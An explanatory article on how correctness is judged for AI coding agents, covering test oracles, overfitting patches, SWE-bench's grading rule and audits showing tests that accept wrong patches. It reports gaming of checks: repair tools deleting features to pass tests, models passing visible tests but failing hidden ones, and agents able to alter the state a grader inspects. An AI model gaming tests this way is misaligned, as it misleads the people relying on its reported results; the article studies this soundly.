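# How correctness is defined and measured for AI agents that do software engineering

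## What does it mean for software to be correct, and why is it often unclear?

A software engineering agent is a language model that works on a program using tools such as a file editor and a command line. A person gives it a codebase (the files that make up the program) and a request in ordinary language, such as "exporting a report crashes when the title is empty". The agent searches the files, reads some of them, edits a few, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and edits again. After dozens or hundreds of these steps, it returns a set of edits called a patch. To compare agents, researchers run them on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of such tasks. Each benchmark has a grader, a procedure that gives each patch a verdict. People take that verdict to mean that the patch is or isn't correct.

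Everyone knows what it means for a sorting routine to be correct, but most commercial software has no complete written specification. Even when a complete specification exists, running the program any practical number of times cannot confirm that it meets the specification on every input. Testing researchers worked through both problems decades before language models wrote any code, and most of their vocabulary applies unchanged to agents.

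### Correct with respect to what?

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. In the simplest formal definition, a specification S is a set of pairs (x, y), where y is an acceptable output for the input x. A program p is correct with respect to S if, for every input x that S covers, the pair (x, p(x)) belongs to S. A single unacceptable output for a covered input therefore makes p incorrect. S may contain several acceptable outputs for one input, so two programs can behave differently and both be correct.

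Now suppose the request to the agent is "round prices to the nearest cent". A price of 0.124 becomes 0.12 and a price of 0.126 becomes 0.13, but the request leaves open how to round 0.125, which lies exactly halfway. Rounding half up gives 0.13. Rounding half to even, which sends a tie to the neighbour whose last digit is even, gives 0.12. Both conventions are common. Python's built-in `round` function returns 0.12 here, and JavaScript's `toFixed` method returns 0.13.

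Rounding half up adds half a cent at every tie, so 10,000 tied prices come out 50 dollars too high in total, while rounding half to even rounds roughly as many ties down as up. "Half up" is also ambiguous for negative amounts, such as refunds. If it means towards the larger number, then −0.125 becomes −0.12, and a customer who paid 0.13 gets 0.12 back.

Whether a patch that returns 0.12 is correct depends on whether the request is the whole specification. If it is, both answers are acceptable and both patches are correct. If the shop's accountant has something more definite in mind that the request only sketches, one of the patches is wrong, and nobody can tell which from the request alone.

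A program can also meet its specification without meeting the user's need. Suppose the shop had specified "round half up" and the agent had followed that rule, but the tax office required half to even. The program would match its specification, but the shop couldn't use it. Meir Lehman, a software researcher, made this point in a 1980 paper quoted in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (Colyer, 2020). He wrote that a program may be "formally correct but useless", or may break its stated specification and still serve its users well.

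### The oracle problem

Even for a single run of a program, it can be hard to tell whether the output is right. Testing researchers call any procedure for deciding this an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey that drew on 694 publications, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. It defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what the tester did to the system and what the tester then observed, and returns true or false, or for some behaviour returns nothing. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. It remains even when a machine generates the test inputs, because someone still has to know what the outputs should be. According to the survey, this problem had received much less attention than the problem of generating inputs.

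Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. People write these programs to find an answer they don't already have, so they have nothing to compare the output against. Most work that agents do is less extreme. The shop's accountant, for example, could settle the 0.125 case in ten seconds. But somebody has to think of asking, and it isn't feasible to pay a person to judge every output of every run.

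People use partial oracles in place of a complete one, and the rounding request shows the limits of each. The most common is a handful of worked examples, such as an expected output of 0.12 for input 0.124. The examples don't settle how to round a tie such as 0.125 unless someone includes that case, and a developer who writes a test expecting 0.13 for 0.125 has made a decision that the request left open.

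An older version of the program can also serve as an oracle, or standard of correctness. In regression testing, which relies on this idea, developers rerun old tests to see whether a change has broken anything that used to work. This works for behaviour that should stay the same, but it can't judge a newly requested change, because the old version is assumed to be wrong there. In Barr and colleagues' formal account, when requirements change, the new oracle must differ from the old one on some of the same inputs.

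The tester can also compare two programs that separate teams wrote for the same job, which Weyuker and a co-author called a pseudo-oracle. With three or more versions, the tester can accept the majority's answer. One version in Python and one in JavaScript would disagree at 0.125, which would at least alert the tester to the tie. Two versions that both relied on Python's `round` would agree on 0.12, and the tester would not notice the tie.

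A tester can also check a property that correct outputs must have, without knowing the outputs themselves. For example, e^0.3 times e^−0.3 equals 1, so a tester can run an exponential function on both inputs and multiply the results. Researchers have tested web search engines this way, by checking that a search for "A or B" returns at least as many pages as a search for A alone. For the rounding function, one such property is that the result never differs from the input by more than half a cent. This check catches a function that chops off the extra digits (0.126 would become 0.12, which is 0.6 of a cent away), but it accepts both ways of rounding a tie, since each result is exactly half a cent from the input.

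The crudest check is that the program does not crash. It requires no knowledge of what the program is for, so a rounding function that returned 7.00 for every price would pass. Human judgement is at the other extreme, because it can draw on informal, unwritten expectations and knowledge of the trade. But it is slow, expensive and unreliable. In one experiment that the survey reports, people reviewed rules that a tool had inferred from runs of Java programs, and they misjudged half of the incorrect rules.

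### What testing can establish

Even a tester with a perfect oracle has to decide how many inputs to try. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a computer at his university whose documentation described a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The specification is clear, and anyone can check a product by hand. The number of cases is finite, at 2^54, or about 18 million billion. But each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

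Faster hardware does not make exhaustive testing practical. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would get through Dijkstra's list in about seven months. But today's processors multiply 64-bit integers, which makes 2^128 possible pairs, and testing them all at the same speed would take around 10^22 years. A multiplier also has only two inputs, while a web server's behaviour depends on its configuration, its stored data and the order in which requests arrive.

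So testers check only a sample of the possible inputs. Dijkstra observed that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but that its users still demanded it get every possible one right, because nobody could know in advance which ones would come up. Passing tests prove only that the program works on the inputs tested, which led to his best-known remark, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Wayne points out an exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few enough possible inputs to test them all, testing amounts to proof.

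Large programs are harder to get right. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is about 37%. He proposed reasoning about the program's structure instead of treating it as a sealed box, an approach that leads to mathematical proof. But a proof also needs a specification, and it would not settle the 0.125 case.

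### Specifications that move

Dijkstra's multiplier was also a convenient example because multiplication does not change. In a 1980 paper, Lehman sorted programs into three types by how they relate to the world around them. An S-program is completely defined by its specification, and the programmer's only concern is to solve the stated problem correctly. A P-program solves a real-world problem. Its problem statement is an approximation that partly reflects the analyst's viewpoint, so people judge the program by how well its results work in practice. An E-program mechanizes a human or social activity, and once people start using it, it becomes part of the situation it was built for. Staff reorganize their work around the new system and then need different things from it.

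Pricing software is in the last group. When Canada withdrew its one-cent coin in 2013, stores had to round cash totals to the nearest five cents. A function that had calculated totals correctly for years became wrong for cash sales, even though nobody had changed its code.

Lehman drew from this the law that a P or E program must keep changing or become steadily less useful. The evidence for his laws as a group is fairly thin. He later wrote in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that they grew out of a 1968 study and a long investigation of one IBM operating system, OS/360. The classification doesn't depend on statistics, though, and Barr and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion, that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all".

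Lehman also held that one can always divide a large program until every piece is small enough to be an S-program. That may be why correctness seems so straightforward in programming exercises. "Return the median of three numbers" is a complete specification. When an agent edits a real codebase, the specification of the piece it works on depends on what the rest of the system requires and what users expect at the time. A benchmark has to fix these requirements and expectations at some date, and its verdicts are relative to them.

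### Plausible patches

Researchers in automated program repair, the field that tries to fix bugs by machine, ran into these problems well before anyone used language models for the task. GenProg, one of their best-known systems, started from a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It made random edits, deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. It kept and recombined the variants that passed more tests, and stopped when one passed them all. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

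Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches, along with those of two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if it produced the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
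|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported fixes were not even plausible. Some of the test scripts never checked the program's output, only that it finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. The patches that passed when the output was checked mostly removed functionality. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches. If one test fails because a feature misbehaves, and no test requires the feature to exist, then deleting the feature makes every test pass. Some of these patches also opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it did as well as the other three. When they gave GenProg stronger tests and reran it on the bugs it had patched wrongly, it produced no patches.

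According to a footnote in the same study, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were not bugs. The developers had deliberately changed what the program did, and the benchmark counted the old behaviour as a defect.

In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested this suspicion in a controlled experiment. It used 998 buggy versions of six small programs from a first-year programming course, each with two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. The repair systems worked with one suite, and the researchers judged the patches with the other. Patches often passed the suite used for repair but failed the other. This is called overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. Suites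 that exercised more of the program led to better patches. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the repair systems were as likely to break something as to fix it. The students overfitted too, and the repair systems did no worse than they did. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact rates don't transfer to large software.

Language models also write patches that pass the tests they are shown but fail others. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, measured this on 449 tasks from real Python projects, using model-written tests as the visible tests and keeping the benchmark's own tests hidden. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed the visible tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the failure rate was 33.0%. When the models could revise failing patches while seeing the visible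 tests, Claude got 22 more patches to pass them, but about two thirds of these failed the hidden tests. Ahmed and Shinnar note that even the hidden tests are only a proxy for correctness.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a plausible but wrong patch that an agent wrote for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although the coordinates were 1 and 2. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The developers' fix kept the check and corrected how it recognized imaginary numbers.

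*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further and argues that overfitting is unavoidable without full specifications, because a test suite is then only a partial oracle and some wrong patches will always pass. This seems right as a claim about what tests can guarantee, but it doesn't determine how often overfitting happens. Smith and colleagues had already found that better test suites reduce it.

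### Two kinds of grading error

The SymPy patch is a false acceptance, because the grader passed work that was wrong. The opposite error, a false rejection, is failing work that is right. Barr and colleagues describe the same distinction by comparing a real oracle, D, with an imaginary one, the ground truth G, that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is right, so a false acceptance is a failure of soundness. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is right, so a false rejection is a failure of completeness. They write that, in general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete. Nobody can consult G except in the most trivial cases, so whenever researchers report how often a grader errs, they have compared it with another grader they trust more, such as a larger set of tests or a careful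 human reader.

A grader can avoid all false acceptances by failing everything, or all false rejections by passing everything. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error by having agents write tests for 619 tasks and running those tests on tens of thousands of patches. The tests from GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest share among the 12 agent set-ups compared, but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones.

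Tests for the rounding function can produce both errors. If they contain only 0.124 and 2.00, a patch that chops off the extra digits will pass, which is a false acceptance on any reading of the request. If another test expects 0.13 for 0.125, a patch that rounds half to even will fail. This is a false rejection if the request was the whole specification. The rejection is correct if the shop had always rounded half up in its books and the agent could have seen this in the codebase.

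Lu and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind. A user of the web server Caddy reported that one of its settings, `default_bind`, failed when given more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test for this issue that correctly failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. But the test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The user's report specified neither behaviour. Lu and colleagues count both differences as mistakes in the model's test because they take the official tests as ground truth.

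## How does a benchmark decide that an agent has solved a task?

A benchmark needs official tests, like the ones that decided the Caddy dispute. Its makers can write these themselves, but this is slow, and they may not know what the project's maintainers wanted. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) instead took tests from the project's own history, and most later benchmarks have either copied this method or tried to fix its flaws.

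Public software projects keep bug reports, called issues, online along with the pull requests that fixed the bugs. A pull request is a patch that a developer submits to the project for review, and careful developers include a test for the bug in it. The project's history then contains a description of the problem, the code from before the fix, a fix that the project accepted, and at least one test that fails on the broken code and passes on the fixed code.

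### Turning a merged fix into a task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request if the project had merged it (accepted it into the codebase), if its text linked to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and if it edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. They split each of the 11,407 that remained into edits to test files and all other edits. The other edits became the reference patch, the solution that counts as correct in the benchmark.

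Next, they restored each codebase to its state just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the tests again. They dropped a candidate if the software did not install, or if no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests call a function that the fix itself introduced, since an agent could not be expected to guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django, a framework for building websites. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the reference patch adds or removes 33 lines.

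The agent gets the issue text and the restored codebase, but no test for the bug. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) points out that older program-repair benchmarks did supply tests that exposed the bug. The repair tool GenProg could not start without a failing test, which a developer who opens a new bug report usually doesn't have.

In 2023, a search tool picked some files and the model wrote a patch in one go, without exploring the code. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a more recent set-up, in which the agent works inside a container (an isolated Linux environment) with a command line and a file editor. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes all project history from after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. The prompt also tells the agent not to modify the tests.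 Without that instruction, an agent might rename a method, update the visible tests to match, and then fail because the project's own tests still use the old name.

### The grading rule

Once the agent has finished, the grader takes a fresh copy of the old codebase, adds the developers' test edits and the agent's patch, and runs the test files that the original pull request edited. Let C be the old codebase with the new tests added, r the reference patch, a the agent's patch, and T the set of tests in those files. Write C + r for the codebase with the reference patch applied. Two groups of tests count:

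F = {t in T : t fails on C and passes on C + r}

P = {t in T : t passes on C and passes on C + r}

The tests in F are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check that the agent made the requested change. The tests in P are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that the patch did not break what already worked. The verdict is

solved(a) = 1 if every test in F ∪ P passes on C + a, and 0 otherwise.

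The resolution rate is the average score over all tasks. A test missing from the results counts as failed, and a patch that the grader cannot apply scores 0.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and there is no partial credit. Jimenez and colleagues name the intermediate outcomes, such as "breaking resolved" for a patch that makes the requested change and breaks something else, but these patches score the same as one that does nothing.

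### A worked example

One of the Django tasks, django-11099, concerns a bug in how Django checks new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the name, the `$` marks the end, and the part in between allows one or more letters, digits, underscores or the signs `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so Django would accept "joe" followed by a newline as a valid username. Grosse suggested using `\A` and `\Z`, which match only at the true start and end.

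The fix that Django merged changed one line in the validator for ASCII usernames and one in the validator for Unicode usernames. The diff printed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that the fix replaced `$` with `\Z` and left `^` unchanged.

In the later Django version 4.2, *test_validators.py* has one test for each validator. Each test lists names that the validator must accept, such as "joe" and "jean-marc", and names that it must reject, such as "o'connell" and a name ending in a newline. Both tests fail at the newline on the old code and pass with the merged fix, so they behave as fail-to-pass tests.

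The rest of the file tests the rules for passwords, for example that a password of seven characters is too short when the minimum is eight. These tests pass before and after the fix. A patch to the username pattern is unlikely to break the password rules, but these tests would still catch a syntax error in the file that holds the username validators, because the test file could not load the validators and every test would fail.

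The table shows how the two username tests treat four patterns, assuming the agent puts the same one in both validators.

| Pattern | `joe` | `joe` + newline | `joe@example.com` | Username tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `^[\w.@+-]+$` (old code) | accepted | accepted | accepted | fail |
| `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` (merged fix) | accepted | refused | accepted | pass |
| `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` (Grosse's suggestion) | accepted | refused | accepted | pass |
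| `^[\w-]+\Z` | accepted | refused | refused | pass |

Grosse's pattern passes although it differs from the merged one, because the tests check only which names are accepted. An agent that corrected only one of the two validators would fail one test and therefore the whole task. Deleting the check, as GenProg might have done, would also fail, because the tests expect "o'connell" to be rejected.

The last pattern fixes the newline bug but is wrong because it stops people from using an email address as a username, which Django allows. It passes the tests because none of the usernames they require Django to accept contains a full stop, an `@` or a `+`. A test in another file might catch this, but the grader runs only the test files that the pull request edited.

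### What the rule takes for granted

A pass on SWE-bench means "correct" only if the issue is the whole specification, the merged fix is right, the fix's tests define success, the task requires only one patch, and the agent doesn't need to ask questions. These conditions are all close to true for django-11099. In the issue report, Grosse names the faulty pattern, explains why it is faulty and describes what should happen instead.

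Most issues are less helpful, because they were written for people who already knew the project. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) observes that resolving an issue usually takes long exchanges between users and maintainers, often with screenshots. The agent sees none of these and cannot ask questions. If the request is to round prices to the nearest cent, the agent has to pick a rule for ties without knowing whether it will pass the tests.

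The procedure doesn't check whether the merged fix is correct, only that somebody merged it. Every test in F and P passes on C + r by definition, so the reference patch always scores 1, even if it is flawed. If the fix broke a test that used to pass, that test is in neither set, so it doesn't affect the score.

The developers who wrote the tests already knew the fix and wanted to stop the bug from coming back. They weren't trying to judge every other possible patch for the same issue. Later audits have found that such tests pass some incorrect patches and fail some correct ones.

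Even the two-line Django fix was revised during review. An early version also changed `^` to `\A`. A reviewer noted that the tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name, and the developer then realised that `^` and `\A` behave the same way here and changed it back. An agent on SWE-bench gets no review comments and so no chance to revise its patch in response. Its tasks are also short. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) criticises current benchmarks for largely testing small pieces of work such as single pull requests, and offers 20 tasks on which agents read and write an average of 27.2 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

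### Better issues

The easiest way to improve a benchmark is to remove its bad tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague issues, tests that demanded too much and environments that did not run reliably. Three engineers reviewed each task. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which uses the same grading rule and relies on the same assumptions, but those assumptions are more likely to hold for its tasks. However, Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified favours clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, which is "not the messy reality most engineers face".

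For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure for new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had found many faulty tests among the tasks its models kept failing, and signs that models had seen some of the fixes in training. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, specifies each task with a problem statement rewritten by people and a list of requirements, rather than with the issue alone. The requirements include, for example, the web addresses that a new service must respond to. The task also states the name of any new function or class that the tests call. Deng and colleagues had people check the tests and remove any that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, of which 858 are private and another 276 come from the private code of startups. Its reference patches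 average 107 lines, about three times as long as SWE-bench's.

The requirements, however, are partly based on the tests. People normally write a specification first and then tests to check it, but here the tests came first and people wrote down what the tests require. The design therefore assumes that these people noticed every requirement and could state it without giving away the solution. It also changes what a pass means, since Deng and colleagues say their evaluation measures whether a model can implement a change from detailed instructions, not whether it can resolve ambiguity.

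### Single functions and whole machines

Before SWE-bench, the usual test was HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems from 2021. Each problem asks for a single Python function, and the grader runs the function on a few inputs. The grader doesn't rely on a merged fix, and it needs no pass-to-pass tests because there is no surrounding project to break. A short description can also come close to a complete specification, as in Lehman's S-programs. But treating a HumanEval score as a measure of software engineering assumes that a model that can write short functions can also change large programs. The first SWE-bench results were evidence against this assumption. Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the tasks, even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the reference patch edits.

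When an agent stops work on a Terminal-Bench task, a script checks the state of the container it worked in, rather than a patch. If the task was to get a web server running, for instance, the script can request a page and check the response. Other tasks may require the agent to compile a program, train a model or repair a system's configuration. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and an example solution. Scoring is again all or nothing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

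This design needs no merged fix, and the agent can reach the required state by any route. But it relies on the final state being good evidence that the agent did the job, and the agent can change the machine that the script inspects. For version 2.1, 26 tasks were revised, partly to make them harder to cheat on, according to the task library Harbor.

If a task depends on the outside world, changes there can also make a working solution fail. Terminal-Bench 1.0, for example, asked agents to download a video from YouTube. Merrill and Shaw (2025), who helped make the benchmark, explain that YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next. The benchmark has also changed since then, and the instructions for running it now refer to version 4.0.0.

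### Tests written for the task

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 invented tasks set in 91 open-source projects and covering five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the task writers started from scratch and never submitted their solutions to the projects, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in training. The tasks are large, and Datacurve puts the average reference solution at 668 lines.

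DeepSWE's grader runs hand-written tests of the behaviour that the task description asks for. It is meant to accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its functions are called. SWE-bench uses the reference patch to determine which tests count, selecting only those that pass once the patch is applied. DeepSWE doesn't use its reference patch for grading. According to Harbor, the patch is included so that reviewers can spot-check correctness.

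So DeepSWE uses neither the merged fix nor the tests that came with it. It relies more heavily than SWE-bench on the description being complete, and the task writer, rather than the project, decides what the software should do. Somebody asked for the Django fix and Django's maintainers agreed to it, but no maintainer agreed that a DeepSWE feature should exist or behave as described. If the same person writes the description and the tests, a case they overlooked in the description is likely to be missing from the tests as well, a risk much like that of two programs that both rely on Python's `round`.

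La, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *GameEngineBench*, tried to show explicitly how the tests relate to the task description. They took nine game projects built on Unreal Engine 5, removed working features, and wrote a specification of how each missing feature should behave. The agent has to put the feature back. The benchmark has 110 tasks and 1,114 hidden tests, and it maps 1,032 of those tests to the requirement each one checks. An agent solves a task if the project compiles and every test passes.

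The mapping makes it possible to identify which requirement a failed attempt did not meet. Of the 1,210 attempts that La and colleagues graded, 821 compiled and ran but failed at least one test. In 819 of these, at least one failed test traced back to a named requirement.

A named requirement still needs a test that can check whether it is met. Suppose a player in an online game takes damage. A test of one function can check the arithmetic, and a test in a simulated game world can check that the character loses health. Neither can show that the other players' computers receive the new value, so some of the tests run a full session with a server and connected players. Of the 493 attempts that passed every test short of a full session, 209 failed a full-session test. La and colleagues also planted 567 single faults in the reference solutions, and the tests detected 550. They had used the same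 faults to find and fix weak tests, so they regard this detection rate as an upper bound.

GameEngineBench assumes that its list of requirements is complete, rather than that a developer's old tests define success. It still takes the original feature as the model of correct behaviour, and the agent still submits one finished result without asking questions. La and colleagues ran trials with eleven combinations of model and scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools) and revised the tests and instructions based on the failures. They then froze the tests and graded only new attempts by the same combinations. This probably removed many unfair failures, but it also means that the agents worked from instructions that other people had already corrected.

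## How often do tests accept work that is wrong?

Programs usually collect their output in a buffer and send it on in batches. Calling `flush` sends the buffered output immediately, so a user can read "Working..." while the program is still working. Django wraps the output of its command-line tools in an object whose `flush` method once had no effect, and in the SWE-bench task django-13516, the agent has to fix it. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave this task to two small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2.

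The official test swaps the real output for a stand-in that records which of its methods the program calls. It then takes four steps:

1. Write "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. Call the wrapper's `flush`.
3. Write "OK" through the wrapper.
4. Check that the stand-in's own `flush` has run at least once.

Devstral gave the wrapper a `flush` method that passes the call on to the output, if the output has one. Qwen left the wrapper's `flush` as it was and made every write flush the output. With Qwen's patch, steps 1 and 3 each flush the stand-in and step 2 does nothing, but the check in step 4 still succeeds.

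| Code | Official test | Flushes caused by step 2 | Output that has no `flush` method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | fails | 0 | works |
| Merged fix | passes | 1 | works |
| Devstral's patch | passes | 1 | works |
| Qwen's patch | passes | 0 | crashes |

Gao defines T(P) as the test's results on the old code, on patch P and on the merged fix, and O(P) as 1 if an explicit flush reaches the output and 0 if it does not. Both patches have T = (fail, pass, pass), but O is 0 for Qwen's patch and 1 for Devstral's. Any grader that uses only T must give the two patches the same verdict, so it can't be right about both. A better test would clear the stand-in's record after step 1 and check it immediately after step 2. Gao ran a test like this, and Qwen's patch failed while Devstral's passed.

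The official test is even looser. Gao also ran a version that skipped step 2 and bypassed the wrapper when writing. The check still passed with the merged fix, apparently because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it. When Gao kept Python from discarding the wrapper, the check failed.

The first fault in Qwen's patch is arguable. If every write flushes at once, an explicit flush has nothing left to send, and the user sees "Working..." on time. The crash is harder to defend, because Django used to accept output objects that could write but not flush.

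### Different from the reference, or wrong?

Wang and colleagues described the SymPy patch that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates. To find out how common such patches are, they studied 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) had written by early 2025.

For their first check, they ran each project's whole existing test suite, including the files that SWE-bench's grader skips. They ignored tests of coding style and reran the failing tests 20 times with the reference patch to exclude unreliable ones. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes. One of these, for django-13279, was supposed to write session data in an older format, but it failed a test of the existing function that reads this format. The grader never runs the file that contains this test.

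This is their most reliable figure, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. But it only covers mistakes those developers thought to test for. To find others, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which looks for a test on which two patches behave differently.

PatchDiff runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. It then finds the chains of calls that lead from a test to a function that one of the patches changed, and picks the first function outside the test code in each chain. Developers test that function directly, so they presumably care what it does. For up to ten such functions, PatchDiff gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model gets ten attempts per function and two rounds of repairs. PatchDiff then runs each test 20 times with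 each patch and keeps those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

On these tests, 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch. Most of the 260 had passed all the developers' tests, including those that SWE-bench leaves out.

A result can differ without being wrong, as with the two ways of rounding 0.125. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the 260 by hand, using the issue, the code and all the tests. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

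Half of the 22 wrong patches made the change requested in the issue but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Another six fixed the problem for only some inputs. Of the four correct patches, two differed from the reference only because the reference contained changes unrelated to the issue. The other two differed only on inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

Most of the undecided cases depended on details that were missing from the issue. In one, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file. The agent's patch made saving work by dropping the figure's link to its drawing surface, and left the link empty when the figure was loaded again. With the reference patch, the link remained available after loading, but nobody had specified whether it should.

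From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the plausible patches are wrong. If the sample's rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' wider tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff's, which brings the total to roughly 97 of the 877 plausible patches. Counting these as failures would lower the agents' average score by about six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the estimate would rise to about 31%, so most of the uncertainty is about what the users wanted.

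Later work has sometimes missed this distinction. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues for the claim that 29.6% of plausible patches are incorrect, but that figure is the share that behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in its audit of 33 studies. It does not combine the studies' error rates into one figure, because the studies started from different sets of patches and judged them in different ways.

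### Adding tests to SWE-bench

A test that exposes one wrong patch can be added to the benchmark to catch later patches with the same fault. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write such tests. The model received the issue, the original tests and the code, then chose where to add new tests and wrote them. The researchers ran these tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and two researchers reviewed every case where the results differed.

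One task, from the plotting library seaborn, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test removes values from both x and y. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

UTBoost found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were too weak. On those tasks, its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed. Other wrong patches had passed even though the tests were good enough, because SWE-bench extracts the results from the text that the tests print, and its parser sometimes made mistakes. For one Django test, it took a line of description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. A corrected parser exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified.

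With the new tests and the corrected parser, 11 of the 45 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed rank. The top two fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. These changes are modest, but UTBoost could examine only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and agents then passed far fewer tasks than they do now.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to UTBoost with the same lead author, searched much harder for wrong patches that pass the tests. GPT-5 first wrote new tests for the issue, including tests for lines connected to the fix that no test had reached. A model then wrote deliberately wrong versions of the reference patch that still passed the original tests. When these also passed the new tests, GPT-5 added more tests to reject them. The researchers ran the final set of tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the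 end of 2025, and compared the results with those from UTBoost's tests on the same patches.

| Added tests | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score (percentage points) | Correlation with the old ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with overly strict tests | 206 of 500 | 1,683 | 11.22 | 0.86 |
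| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 251 of 500 | 2,184 | 14.56 | 0.82 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved up to first. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score much lower to begin with, the average fall was 16.46 points, which suggests that harder tasks don't come with stronger tests.

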